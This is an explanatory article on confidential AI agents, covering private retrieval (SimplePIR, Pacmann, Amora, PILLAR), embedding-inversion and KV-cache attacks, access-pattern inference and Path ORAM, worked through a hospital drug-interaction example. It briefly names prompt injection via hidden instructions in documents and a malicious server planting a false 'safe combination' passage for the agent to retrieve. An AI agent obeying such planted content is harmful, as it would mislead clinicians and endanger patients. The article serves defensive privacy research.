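# Confidential AI agents: joining private retrieval to secure language-model inference

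## What does an AI agent expose while it works, and to whom?

A confidential AI agent is a program that searches documents, consults a language model and acts on the answer while keeping its user's data unreadable to the companies whose computers do the work. It draws on two fields that developed separately. Private retrieval hides what someone searches for. Secure inference hides what someone asks a model, and some designs also hide the model from the machine that runs it. Ordinary agents have neither protection, and at nearly every step some company's server holds the user's information in readable form.

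### Models, embeddings and search

A language model is a program that continues a text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The model stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run it. The text a user submits is the prompt, and inference means running the model on a prompt to produce an answer.

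The model uses all the earlier tokens to choose the next one. Each of its layers computes two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, which servers keep in memory as the KV cache to avoid computing them again. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) calculates the memory needed by Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta has published. The weights take up 140 GB. Each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes of cache (keys and values, 80 layers, 8 sets per layer, 128 numbers in each, 2 bytes per number), so a text of 128,000 tokens needs another 42 GB. A common data-centre graphics processor holds 80 GB. Operators therefore split such a model over several processors and often move its cache between machines.

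Search needs a second, much smaller model, called an embedding model. It turns a passage into a fixed-length list of numbers, its embedding, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. "Blood thinner" and "anticoagulant" have no word in common, yet their embeddings are close together. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists q and d, q·d / (|q||d|), which ranges from −1 to 1. Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored embeddings that score highest against the query's embedding.

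Comparing a query with each of a million embeddings takes a lot of computation, so large systems accept an approximate answer. A cluster index sorts the embeddings into groups beforehand and stores the centre of each group. With 1,000 groups of about 1,000 embeddings, the server compares the query with the 1,000 centres, then with the 10,000 or so embeddings in perhaps the ten nearest groups, making about 11,000 comparisons instead of a million. A graph index links each embedding to its near neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the embeddings most similar to the query. The most common version, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), stacks several such graphs, and its search time grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026, *Ghost Vectors*). With either index, the server reads different entries for different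 queries, and the pattern of reads alone can reveal the subject of a search.

Putting the retrieved passages into a model's prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on RAG privacy, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) divide RAG into three stages. During indexing, software cuts documents into chunks and stores an embedding of each. During retrieval, it embeds the question and fetches the most similar chunks. During generation, the model answers with those chunks in its prompt.

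### The agent loop

In an agent, the language model works in repeated steps, searching, calling tools and using the results. A tool is any function outside the model, such as a database lookup or an order form. The model does not run tools itself. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes the usual loop. A program sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with an answer or a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it and sends the model the original messages again, along with the model's reply and the tool's result. This repeats until the model answers or stops for some other reason.

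Each request to the model repeats everything before it, so a fact retrieved early is sent to the model's host again at every later step. Exposure also depends on where a tool runs. The developer's own program normally runs tools the developer wrote, but Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, sometimes for several rounds before the developer's program gets anything back.

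### One task in a hospital

For example, a hospital's AI assistant might search two collections. A medical library serves 1,000,000 public passages from its own machine, and the hospital keeps 65,536 chunks of patient records on a server rented from a cloud company. If each embedding has 768 four-byte numbers, the embeddings take about 3.1 GB for the public collection and 0.2 GB for the private one. The assistant calls a proprietary model with 70 billion weights, about the size of Llama-3-70B. A model company runs this model on graphics processors rented from another cloud company. Only the agent program and the embedding model run on the hospital's own computer.

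Similar products are on sale. OpenAI lets clinicians review authorized patient information in ChatGPT alongside public sources such as PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature. Anthropic offers healthcare organisations a connector between its model Claude and PubMed, which contains more than 35 million items.

A physician asks the assistant whether a 71-year-old patient can take fluconazole, an antifungal drug. The patient already takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and fluconazole strengthens its effect. The task takes six steps, each of them a search or a tool call followed by one call to the model. The program runs the first search on the physician's question as it stands, the model requests the other five actions, and its sixth reply is the answer. (INR, in steps 2 and 5, measures how slowly the blood clots.)

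| Step | What leaves the hospital | Whose machine can read it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search of the records | Embedding of the question, patient's record number | Cloud company hosting the records | Five chunks, one with the medication list |
| 2. Search of the records | Embedding of "latest INR and kidney function", record number | Cloud company hosting the records | Five chunks of laboratory results |
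| 3. Search of the public passages | Embedding of "fluconazole with warfarin, bleeding risk" | Medical library | Five passages on the interaction |
| 4. Tool call | Both drugs, doses, age, kidney function | Company behind a drug-interaction checker | A warning |
| 5. Search of the public passages | Embedding of "INR monitoring, fluconazole and warfarin" | Medical library | Five passages of guidance |
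| 6. Tool call | Name, date of birth, order for a blood test | Outside laboratory | A confirmed appointment |

After each of these steps, the model's host receives the whole file so far. If the instructions and question take 1,000 tokens, each chunk 400 and each tool result 500, the prompt grows from 3,000 tokens at the first model call to 10,000 at the sixth, ignoring the model's own short requests. The host receives the medication list from step 1 six times, and by the end the KV cache for this patient takes up about 3.3 GB.

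The hospital could use one provider for everything. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call this centralized arrangement the most common for large services. Fewer parties can then see the hospital's data, but the provider can see the questions, records and answers together.

### Why ordinary encryption leaves the readers in place

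Encrypting all of this traffic and the servers' disks does not change the third column of the table. Encryption in transit protects data between two computers, and the receiving computer decrypts it on arrival. Encryption at rest protects the data on a stolen disk, but the server decrypts a file before using it. Ordinary software computes on decrypted data, so the embeddings, prompt, weights and KV cache all sit in memory as plaintext during search and inference.

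The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), a group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, calls this third state "data in use" and cites the breach at the retailer Target, where attackers scraped data out of memory. The operator, meaning whoever controls the servers, can read a customer's memory without breaking in, because it controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among customers. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that protections inside the application do not prevent this. Microsoft says its Azure cloud already encrypts data at rest and in transit, but customers need special hardware to shield data in use from the operator.

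An operator can also reconstruct a prompt from the KV cache, which holds intermediate values the model computes for each token. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Shadow in the Cache*, and report that services almost always process, move and store the cache unencrypted. Their most general attack requires the model's weights. It runs candidate tokens through a copy of the model, keeps the one whose cache entry matches the captured entry, and moves on to the next position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why this matching succeeds. It proves that, for almost every setting of the weights, different prompts leave a standard language model in different internal states. Billions of comparisons on six models also found no two prompts with the same state. The proof does not cover models with rounded weights,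 which operators often use to save memory. Even so, encrypting the prompt protects very little if the intermediate values remain readable.

### Turning embeddings back into text

The search servers in steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 receive embeddings, which are lists of numbers that no person can read but that a trained model may be able to turn back into text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tests how well an attacker can do this. The attacker has obtained an embedding, knows which embedding model produced it and can run other texts through that model. The attacker uses about 8.8 million web passages and their embeddings to train one model to guess the text behind an embedding and another to correct the guess. The second model embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and rewrites the guess, up to five times. Training against either of the two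 commercial embedding models in the study took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

The attack was tested on 800 texts in each of five categories, each text 60 to 80 characters long. It counted as successful only when it recovered the whole text, though differences in capitals and stray spaces were ignored. It recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 31.6% against Mistral's commercial model and 14.8% against GTR-base, an older open model. It succeeded less often on other kinds of text. Against the OpenAI model, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 14.4% of sentences from Wikipedia.

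Some of the attack's success may come from guessing, since many health prompts follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with the wrong embedding to measure how often the model guesses the right text. They also warn against applying the figures to clinical notes. That warning applies more to the hospital's stored records than to its searches, which are the kind of short health question the attack recovered most often.

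The evidence for stored records is mixed. Chakraborttii and colleagues took embeddings that databases had marked as deleted but left on disk, and reconstructed text from them. From 1,000 synthetic patient records they recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but only 3.4% of drugs and no record numbers. The same attack on random numbers never produced a correct surname, so these embeddings did carry the information. On Wikipedia text, the attack kept 93% of its reconstruction quality when each number in an embedding was compressed to a single byte, a common way to save space. On real intensive-care notes, the overlap between the original and reconstructed text stayed below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.232 after retraining on clinical text, but that text included notes from the same collection, so the higher score probably overstates how well the attack works.

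An operator that only hosts an index may not know which embedding model its customer uses, but this also gives little protection. Raelijohn and colleagues could identify the right model from a list of candidates by sending a search system well-chosen queries and looking only at which documents it returned.

### Who hides what from whom

Many papers on RAG privacy claim to prevent leakage, but Bodea and colleagues found that few specify which leak they mean. What an agent exposes depends on which party is receiving the data. One company can fill several roles, and a model company that owns its servers doesn't need to protect its data from a separate operator.

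| Party | In the hospital example | What it wants hidden | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The physician and the hospital, on the patient's behalf | Questions, search embeddings, prompts, answers | Operators, the library, the model company; tool providers, beyond what a tool needs |
| Owner of the documents (private) | The hospital | 65,536 record chunks, their embeddings, which ones the agent reads | Operators, the model company |
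| Owner of the documents (public) | The medical library | Nothing here; in a licensed collection, every passage the user has not paid for | Users |
| Owner of the model | The model company | The weights and its standing instructions to the model | Users, the operator of the graphics processors |
| Operator | The two cloud companies | Other customers' data, its own systems | Each customer |
| Tool provider | The interaction checker and the laboratory | Its database, code and access keys | Users, other tool providers |

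How hard it is to hide information also depends on what an adversary is willing to do. A semi-honest (or "honest-but-curious") adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. A malicious adversary may also deviate from the protocol, for instance by sending malformed answers or running different software from what it promised. Protection against semi-honest adversaries usually adds less overhead, and many designs offer only that. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) introduces *Talaria*, a system for confidential inference on rented servers, and explicitly excludes cloud providers that deviate at will, on the ground that such companies have money and reputation to lose. That is a fair assumption about a company's policy, but it is less convincing for a rogue employee or an intruder who has taken over the company's machines.

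One design can make different assumptions about different parties. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026), which is about searching a company's proprietary documents, assumes a semi-honest owner who might profile users. It also guards against a malicious user who tries to unlock more documents than the search allows.

Parties collude when they pool what each has seen. *PRAG* (2026), a system for searching encrypted embeddings, assumes that its server does not collude with anyone. In *GoldenRetriever* (2026), the search server selects documents without learning which ones, and a separate model server decrypts them to write the answer. If the companies running the two servers colluded, the search company would learn which documents were selected.

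Forough and colleagues rank four attackers by strength: an outsider who can only feed the agent malicious content, such as a document with hidden instructions for the model (prompt injection); another customer on the same machine; the operator; and a compromised agent among several that work together.

Confidentiality, the concern so far, means that outsiders cannot read the data. Integrity means that they cannot alter data or computation unnoticed. An operator could swap two patients' medication lists without reading either, and the physician would get a fluent answer based on the wrong patient's list.

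Five techniques recur in attempts to close these gaps. Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a client fetch a record from a server without revealing which record. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) lets a client read and write its own encrypted storage on a server without revealing which items it accesses. Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the key holder can decrypt. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory the hardware is meant to keep unreadable to the machine's operator.

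Homomorphic encryption and TEEs also differ on integrity. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that homomorphic encryption alone cannot ensure that the server performed the right operations on the data. A TEE protects the code as well as the data, provided that the hardware is not compromised.

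## How can an agent search someone else's collection without revealing its query?

In steps 3 and 5 of the hospital's task, the assistant sends the medical library an embedding, and the server's operator may be able to turn it back into a question about fluconazole and warfarin. The passages are public, so only the query needs hiding. The simplest way to hide it is to download the whole collection and search it locally. The million embeddings take up 768 MB if each number is stored in one byte instead of four, and the text adds about 1.6 GB, at roughly 1.6 KB a passage. A hospital could manage that, but it would be hard on a phone, or with a collection that is a hundred times larger or changes every day. Private information retrieval (PIR) offers the same secrecy with far less traffic.

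### Fetching a record without naming it

The original PIR protocols, from 1995, need several servers with identical copies of the collection, and the servers can work out the query if they share what they receive. In 1997 Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky showed that one server is enough if the client encrypts its request. Single-server PIR remained slow, however, because without preprocessing the server must process the entire collection for every query. Skipping a record would reveal that the client did not want it.

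*One Server for the Price of Two* (Henzinger, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimplePIR, a protocol that brings the server's work close to its minimum. SimplePIR processes 10 GB of data per second on one processor core, 81% of the speed at which the core can read memory. The fastest earlier single-server scheme processed 259 MB per second on short records.

SimplePIR arranges a collection of N numbers as a matrix D with √N rows and √N columns. To get the number in row i and column j, a client writes a list u of √N numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in position j. Multiplying D by u gives column j. Sending u as it is would reveal j, so the client encrypts u with a scheme that lets the server add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones. The server multiplies D by the encrypted list and returns column j, still encrypted.

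All the arithmetic is modulo a large number q, which means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Everyone knows a random matrix A. For each query the client draws a fresh list of secret numbers s and a list of small random errors e, and sends

query = A·s + e + Δ·u,

where Δ is a scaling factor that keeps the data well above the errors. Without the errors, the server could find s by solving ordinary linear equations. With them, the task becomes the "learning with errors" problem, and the best known attacks on SimplePIR's version would take about 2¹²⁸ operations.

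The server's answer is D·query = D·A·s + D·e + Δ·D·u. To read it, the client has to subtract D·A·s. The product D·A does not depend on the query, so the server calculates it once and gives it to every client as the "hint". The server therefore does 99.9% of its work before the first query. After subtracting, the client has Δ times column j of D, plus a small error that it removes by rounding to the nearest multiple of Δ.

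A version small enough to check by hand uses q = 1,000, Δ = 100 and a collection of nine digits in three rows, (3, 1, 4), (1, 5, 9) and (2, 6, 5). The client wants the 9 in row 2, column 3. The public matrix A is the single column (217, 540, 863), the secret s is 354, and the errors are (1, −1, 2).

| Step | Who | Calculation, modulo 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Server, once | Each row of D times A; for row 2, 1×217 + 5×540 + 9×863 | 643, 684, 989 |
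| Query | Client | 217×354 + 1; 540×354 − 1; 863×354 + 2 + 100 | 819, 159, 604 |
| Answer | Server | Each row of D times the query; for row 2, 1×819 + 5×159 + 9×604 | 32, 50, 612 |
| Subtraction | Client | Answer minus hint × 354; for row 2, 50 − 684×354 | 410, 914, 506 |
| Rounding | Client | Nearest multiple of 100, divided by 100 | 4, 9, 5 |

The client gets all of column 3 and keeps the 9. The server receives 819, 159 and 604, and nothing marks the third as the client's choice. In this toy example, the server could still try all 1,000 possible secrets. SimplePIR uses 1,024 secret numbers, each with about four billion possible values, which is far too many combinations to try.

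For the medical library, N is 1,000,000 × 768 = 768 million one-byte numbers, and √N is about 27,700. Each number in the query and the answer takes four bytes, so a lookup sends about 111 KB in each direction. The hint has 1,024 four-byte numbers per row, or about 113 MB in total, and the client can reuse it until the collection changes. At 10 GB per second, one core answers a query in about 0.08 seconds. Storing each embedding vertically within a column fits 36 embeddings per column, so each lookup returns 36 embeddings with no extra communication or computation.

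Henzinger and colleagues also offer DoublePIR, which cuts the hint to 16 MB by running the protocol a second time on the hint itself. This works for one-byte records, but the hint grows in proportion to record length. For 768-byte embeddings it would exceed 10 GB, many times the size of the embeddings.

### Why a search is harder than a lookup

To use PIR, a client must already know which record it wants, such as record number 48,213. The hospital's assistant has only an embedding and needs to find the records closest to it. An ordinary server would compare that embedding with those of its records, but this server must not see the query.

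An index makes private search harder. Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation handle calculations whose steps are all fixed in advance, but each step of a search through a graph index depends on the query and on what the previous step found. The search also has to run for the same number of steps every time, because stopping as soon as it found good results would reveal something about the query to the server.

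Tiptoe, a private web search system from 2023, avoided these difficulties by using clusters. On its own machine, the client picks the cluster whose centre is closest to its embedding. The server then calculates similarity scores for that cluster under encryption, in a single exchange of messages. This makes the search less accurate, because many of the nearest neighbours lie in neighbouring clusters. An ordinary search engine could search more clusters with little extra work, but in Tiptoe each additional cluster requires more encrypted computation.

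In *Pacmann*, Zhou, Shi and Fanti (2025) measured the loss on 3.2 million web passages from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions with known relevant passages. As a stand-in for Tiptoe, they searched one cluster per query using unencrypted, full-precision numbers, which should do at least as well as Tiptoe. This search found the most relevant passage for about 29% of the questions, while their own system, Pacmann, found it for about 63%.

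In Pacmann, the client runs the search. The server publishes a graph in which every embedding links to exactly 32 others, so the number of links reveals nothing. At each hop, the client uses PIR to fetch the neighbours of its best candidates, compares them with the query locally, and chooses where to go next. A search visits hundreds or thousands of embeddings. Zhou and colleagues estimate that searching 10 million embeddings would take about 90 seconds with SimplePIR, which scans everything for each request, compared to 1.5 seconds with the PIR scheme they chose.

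That scheme, called Piano, saves time by having the client prepare. The client streams the whole collection through its memory once and keeps only the sums of many random sets of records, along with a few single records. Later, to fetch record x, it takes a stored set that contains x, swaps x for a record y that it already has, and asks the server for the sum of the altered set. The server sees a random-looking list that reveals nothing about x. The client then calculates

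x = (stored sum) − (server's sum) + y.

The server adds up only about √N records for each request instead of reading all N.

Pacmann requires the client to transfer a lot of data. On the 3.2 million MS MARCO passages, with embeddings shortened to 192 numbers, one search took 20 rounds of messages and 1.1 seconds over a simulated connection with a 50-millisecond round trip. It moved only 1.5 MB while the user waited, but searching uses up some of the stored sums, and replacing those took another 60.1 MB per search, on top of the 2.7 GB the client had streamed at the start. Pacmann therefore suits a hospital with a fast connection better than a phone. It also has no natural way to handle a collection that changes.

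### Fetching a whole neighbourhood at once

*Amora* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the graph and returns to SimplePIR, whose full scan had seemed far too slow for the job, but makes each scan return much more. A graph search needs the similarity score of every embedding it meets, but the list of links for only the few it follows, so Amora stores the scoring data and the links in separate matrices.

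To compute the scores, Amora divides the graph into partitions of closely linked embeddings. Traffic is lowest with √(N/d) partitions, where d is the length of an embedding. For the medical library, that means 36 partitions of about 27,800 passages each. Each embedding is laid out along a row of the matrix, and each partition has its own block of 768 columns. To score a partition, the client puts its query embedding into that partition's block, fills the rest of the list with zeros, and encrypts it. When the server multiplies the matrix by the encrypted list, each row gives the similarity between the query and one passage. The matrix is the same size as before and the messages are still about 111 KB each way, but the client now gets 27,800 scores instead of 36 embeddings.

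The client has already downloaded the centre of every partition, and it starts by picking the one nearest its query. It fetches the scores for that partition, takes the best passages, and fetches their links from the second matrix. The links point into other partitions, and the client requests scores for the most promising of those. It repeats this a fixed number of times and fills any unused places with dummy requests, so the server sees the same number and size of messages for every query.

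Wang and colleagues compared Amora with Pacmann on five collections, using an eight-core desktop processor. They ran each system for the fewest rounds needed to reach a target accuracy. In the table, accuracy on the first four collections is recall, the share of the true ten nearest neighbours that the search found. For MS MARCO it is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score for each query. The score is 1 if the relevant passage comes first, ½ if it comes second and so on, and 0 if it is not in the first ten.

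| Collection | Embeddings × length | Accuracy, Amora / Pacmann | Latency in seconds, Amora / Pacmann | Traffic per search in MB, Amora / Pacmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT1M (images) | 1 million × 128 | 0.921 / 0.901 | 0.289 / 0.855 | 0.75 / 22.89 |
| Deep1M (images) | 1 million × 96 | 0.922 / 0.902 | 0.405 / 0.849 | 1.24 / 18.46 |
| SIFT10M (images) | 10 million × 128 | 0.920 / 0.903 | 0.824 / 1.489 | 3.62 / 87.42 |
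| AGNEWS (news text) | 769,000 × 1,024 | 0.936 / 0.911 | 0.241 / 0.544 | 0.89 / 82.88 |
| MS MARCO (web text) | 8.8 million × 768 | 0.253 / 0.240 | 1.771 / 1.557 | 7.45 / 404.78 |

For SIFT1M, Wang and colleagues also give Pacmann's traffic as 17.17 MB. Pacmann's traffic includes data for replacing used-up sums, mostly sent after the user has the answer, so Amora's advantage while the user waits is smaller than it appears in the last column. The latency figures include computing time and 50 milliseconds per round, but not data transfer time. At 100 megabits per second, transferring Amora's 7.45 MB for MS MARCO would add about 0.6 seconds.

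Amora is slower than Pacmann on MS MARCO because its server reads the entire collection for every request, and this was the largest collection by total size. On a slower network Amora would be faster again, since it needs 5 rounds of communication and Pacmann needs 24. According to Wang and colleagues, the two would be equally fast at a round trip of about 61 milliseconds.

The AGNEWS collection is almost exactly as large as the medical library's embeddings, so it gives a fair idea of the delay and traffic the hospital could expect. After a one-time download of about 167 MB, steps 3 and 5 would together take roughly half a second and use roughly 1.8 MB of traffic, not counting the passages.

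### Getting the text, and searching by keyword

This kind of search returns a list of record numbers, but the model needs the text. The hospital now knows which records it wants, so it can fetch them with ordinary PIR. By SimplePIR's formulas, 1.6 GB of text forms a matrix 40,000 on a side. Fetching five passages would then take about 1.6 MB of traffic and 0.8 seconds on one core, plus a second hint of about 164 MB.

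*PIR-RAG* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) merges the two stages. Its client picks the nearest cluster, uses a single PIR query to download the full text of every document in it, and ranks the documents itself. On 5,000 MS MARCO documents this took 16.84 seconds. A graph search modelled on Pacmann took 12.99 seconds but returned no text. The graph search also ranked documents better, scoring 0.901 against PIR-RAG's 0.799 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The team built its own versions of both rival systems, and its version of Tiptoe lets the server see which cluster the client wants, which Tiptoe itself hides. The bigger problem is the download, which grew from 47.6 MB to 474 MB as the test collection grew. Five thousand of the medical library's passages come to only about 8 MB, so anyone could download all of them instead.

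Many searches can start with keywords instead of embeddings. "Fluconazole" and "warfarin" are rare words, so a passage that contains both is probably relevant. *PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea for private search. The server builds a table in which each row holds the embeddings of the passages that rank highest for a particular word, or for several words that share the row. The client works out which rows its words belong to, fetches them in one batch with PIR, and ranks the passages against its query embedding on its own machine. It always requests the same number of rows, so the server cannot tell how many words it is searching for.

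At its fastest setting, this took 0.098 seconds on all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, compared with 0.293 seconds for Pacmann's fastest setting. The test assumed a 50-millisecond round trip and 400 megabits per second. A slower version, PILLAR-Tree, searches down a tree of passage groups, choosing branches by the highest keyword score in each group. Its most accurate setting had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.318. When a small language model wrote answers from the retrieved passages and a larger one graded the answers for relevance, PILLAR-Tree's best setting scored 0.75. Pacmann's best scored 0.72 and took more than twice as long. The 0.03 difference in model-assigned grades is slight, so the gain in speed is the stronger result.

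PILLAR uses the same kind of PIR as Pacmann, so its client must also process the whole collection before the first search. A keyword search for "blood thinner" will miss a passage that mentions only "anticoagulants", no matter how good the later ranking is.

### Collections that the user must not see

These designs assume that the collection is public. SimplePIR gives the client a whole column even when the client needs only one record, and Pacmann streams the whole collection through the client's machine. A publisher that charges for each article could not accept either design. It would need a protocol that hides the query from the server and everything but the results from the user.

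*SANNS* (Chen, Chillotti and colleagues, 2020) performs this kind of search by combining oblivious RAM with garbled circuits, a technique in which one party scrambles a calculation so that the other can carry it out without seeing the values inside. Each query generates several gigabytes of traffic. Panther, a more recent system, replaces the oblivious RAM with PIR over clusters. It calculates distances under homomorphic encryption, splits intermediate values into random-looking shares, and uses a garbled circuit only to pick the closest results.

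In the Amora comparison, Wang and colleagues measured Panther at 120.5 MB per search on the AGNEWS collection, with a recall of 0.910, and at 253.3 MB on MS MARCO. Those figures cover only the traffic that protects the query, so protecting the publisher's articles as well would add more. The server indexes for Panther and for Compass, a system for searching private data, reached 200 GB or more on several collections. Amora's savings don't carry over to licensed collections, because its client learns far more than the results, including the score of every passage in a partition and the links between passages.

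Even a perfect protocol of this kind has to return results to the subscriber, who can collect much of the archive by asking enough questions. The publisher therefore still has to limit searches or charge for them.

### Adding noise to the query

The client can instead add random noise to its query's embedding and send the result unencrypted, which takes much less computation. The server then runs an ordinary search. Because the noise shifts the query, the client has to request more results than it needs and sort them itself. RemoteRAG, a 2024 design for document search in the cloud, uses the noisy embedding only to draw up a shortlist, then compares the exact query with the shortlist under encryption. Wally, a 2024 refinement of Tiptoe, takes a related approach. It mixes queries from many anonymous users and guarantees only a statistical limit on what the server can infer about any one of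 them.

Adding noise to the query embedding still leaves the server with a rough idea of the subject. The hospital's noisy query might hide "fluconazole" but still land among passages about blood thinners. Agents also repeat similar searches, which weakens the protection. If an assistant searches five times on nearly the same subject with fresh noise each time, the server can remove more than half of the noise by averaging the five embeddings. This protection may be good enough for a question about restaurants, but when a named hospital asks about a rare disease, even the general subject may be too much to reveal.

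### A server that returns the wrong records

Tiptoe, Pacmann, Amora, PIR-RAG and PILLAR all hide the query from a server that follows the protocol. A malicious server can run the protocol on different data without breaking the encryption. It could replace the library's passage on fluconazole and warfarin with one that calls the combination safe, and the client would decrypt it without noticing the change. It could also overwrite every record with the same false passage, so the client would receive that passage whatever the query.

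Signing each record lets the agent detect tampering, but its reaction to a bad signature can reveal its query. Suppose the server guesses that the hospital's agent is asking about fluconazole and damages only that record. If the agent wanted a different record, the signature is valid and it continues normally. If the guess was right, the signature check fails and the agent retries or reports an error, so the server learns that its guess was correct. Agents that retry automatically are easy targets for this selective-failure attack.

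In *Authenticated private information retrieval*, Colombo, Nikitin and colleagues require the client to reject the answer after any tampering, whichever record it requested, so a rejection reveals nothing about the query. With a single server, the client needs a digest, a short fingerprint of the collection, from a source other than the server, such as the collection's original publisher. The single-server protocols need 30 to 100 times as much computing as the fastest ordinary PIR. With two servers, at least one of them honest, the protection adds almost no overhead. Looking up an encryption key in a directory of 3.5 million took 1.11 seconds, compared with 1.10 seconds without the protection.

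de Castro and Lee (2024), in *VeriSimplePIR*, made the single-server version cheap as well. The client secretly picks some rows of the matrix and, in a preparation step that hides its choice, gets the sum of those rows. In the nine-digit example it might pick rows 1 and 3, whose sum is (5, 7, 9). Multiplying this by the query (819, 159, 604) gives 644, modulo 1,000. The server's answers for rows 1 and 3 were 32 and 612, which also add up to 644. A server that altered one of its answers would escape only if the client had left that row out, which happens half the time. With 128 independent choices of rows, its chance of escaping falls to about 1 in 2¹²⁸.

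The client can reuse its secret choices for as long as the server stays honest, but must repeat the preparation after a failed check. Traffic per query is 1.1 to 1.5 times that of SimplePIR. The client must store more than 1 GiB for a collection of 8 GiB. *Verifiable PIR with Small Client Storage* (Rathee, Lee and Popa, 2025) reduced this to 512 KiB, but its server processes data 2.5 times more slowly.

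VeriSimplePIR does not need a trusted digest, because the client can check that the server has committed to one fixed collection. A server that included a wrong passage from the start would still pass every check, and it could commit to different collections for different clients unless they compared digests. Amora's server only multiplies matrices, so a similar check should work for it too, but Wang and colleagues prove Amora's privacy only for a server that follows the protocol.

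## How can an agent search private records stored on a server that must not read them?

In steps 1 and 2 of the hospital's task, the assistant searches the hospital's own records, which sit on a rented server. The designs for public collections don't work here. Amora's server, for example, calculates similarity scores from embeddings that it can read, and software can turn many embeddings back into text. The hospital therefore has to encrypt both the 65,536 chunks and their embeddings with a key that the server never receives. The server then can't use an ordinary index, because it can't compare encrypted embeddings. The hospital's own program could follow the index instead, fetching encrypted entries and decrypting them as it goes, but the server would see which entries it fetched.

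### What the pattern of reads gives away

Suppose the encryption is perfect and the server can see only which entries each search returns. If two searches a week apart return the same five entries, the assistant is probably dealing with the same patient. The access pattern, the record of which items a client reads or writes and when, grows with every search.

*More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an operator can infer using only the identifiers of the records that each search returns. Its attack, SAGE, scores each pair of records by dividing the number of searches that returned both by the number that returned either. In the paper's example, five searches return the sets {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {2,3,4}, {5,6,7} and {4,5,6}. Records 1 and 2 score 2/3, records 5 and 6 score 1, and records 4 and 5 score 1/4. The weak link between 4 and 5 splits the collection into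 two groups. If the attacker knows that record 2 is about heart disease and record 6 about skin disease, SAGE spreads these labels along the strong links to the other records. It then gives each search the most common label among the records it returned.

In the main test, the attacker watched 2,000 searches that each returned 100 records, and knew the subject of 1% of the records. With news articles in four subjects, SAGE labelled 84.3% of the other records correctly. With medical questions in 21 subjects, it labelled 47.0% of the records and 52.5% of the searches correctly, while always guessing the most common subject would have been right for 9.6% of the records.

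SAGE depends on those known labels. When the attacker knew only how common each subject was, accuracy on the medical questions fell to 7.3%, worse than guessing. The hospital's assistant also retrieves five chunks at a time instead of 100, and SAGE generally did worse with small result sets. But an operator can observe more searches over time, and going from 100 observed searches to 4,000 raised accuracy on the medical questions from 32.8% to 49.6%. Replacing each identifier with a fixed pseudonym does not weaken the attack, because SAGE uses only which identifiers recur together.

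Some attackers can also plant files in a search index, because it takes in emails and shared documents from outsiders. Rathee, Watson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ONYX* that the number of planted files an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of records to track. Most attacks on access patterns, with or without planted files, were developed against keyword search. In one, an attacker who only watched, and who already knew about ten queries, recovered about 85% of queries.

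### Moving every record after every read

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides the access pattern by mixing each read with decoys and then moving the record somewhere else. Most designs build on Path ORAM, a 2013 version that arranges the server's storage as a binary tree of buckets, each with room for four blocks. For the hospital, one block is one encrypted chunk, padded to 4 KB. A tree with 65,536 leaves has 17 levels and 131,071 buckets, with room for about eight times as many chunks as the hospital has. The hospital's program, the client, fills the spare places with dummy blocks, which look the same as real ones once encrypted.

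The client keeps a position map, which assigns each chunk to a random leaf, and a stash, a small local store for chunks that don't currently fit in the tree. Each chunk is always either in the stash or in one of the 17 buckets on the path from the root to its leaf. Suppose the client needs chunk 40,117, the patient's medication list.

1. The client looks up chunk 40,117 in the position map and finds leaf 9,302.
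2. It reads all 17 buckets from the root to leaf 9,302, decrypts the 68 blocks, throws away the dummies and puts the real chunks in the stash. The medication list is now in the stash, if it wasn't there already.
3. It draws a new random leaf for the medication list, say 51,760, and enters it in the position map.
4. It refills the 17 buckets from the stash, placing each chunk as close to the bottom as that chunk's own leaf allows, and encrypts everything afresh before sending it back.

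Leaves 9,302 and 51,760 lie in opposite halves of the tree, so their paths share only the root. The client can write the medication list back only to the root bucket, or keep it in the stash if that bucket is full. Later write-backs along other paths move it further down the tree. When the client next needs the list, it reads the path to leaf 51,760, which was chosen independently of the earlier one. The server sees a series of random paths whether the hospital reads one chunk a thousand times or a thousand different chunks.

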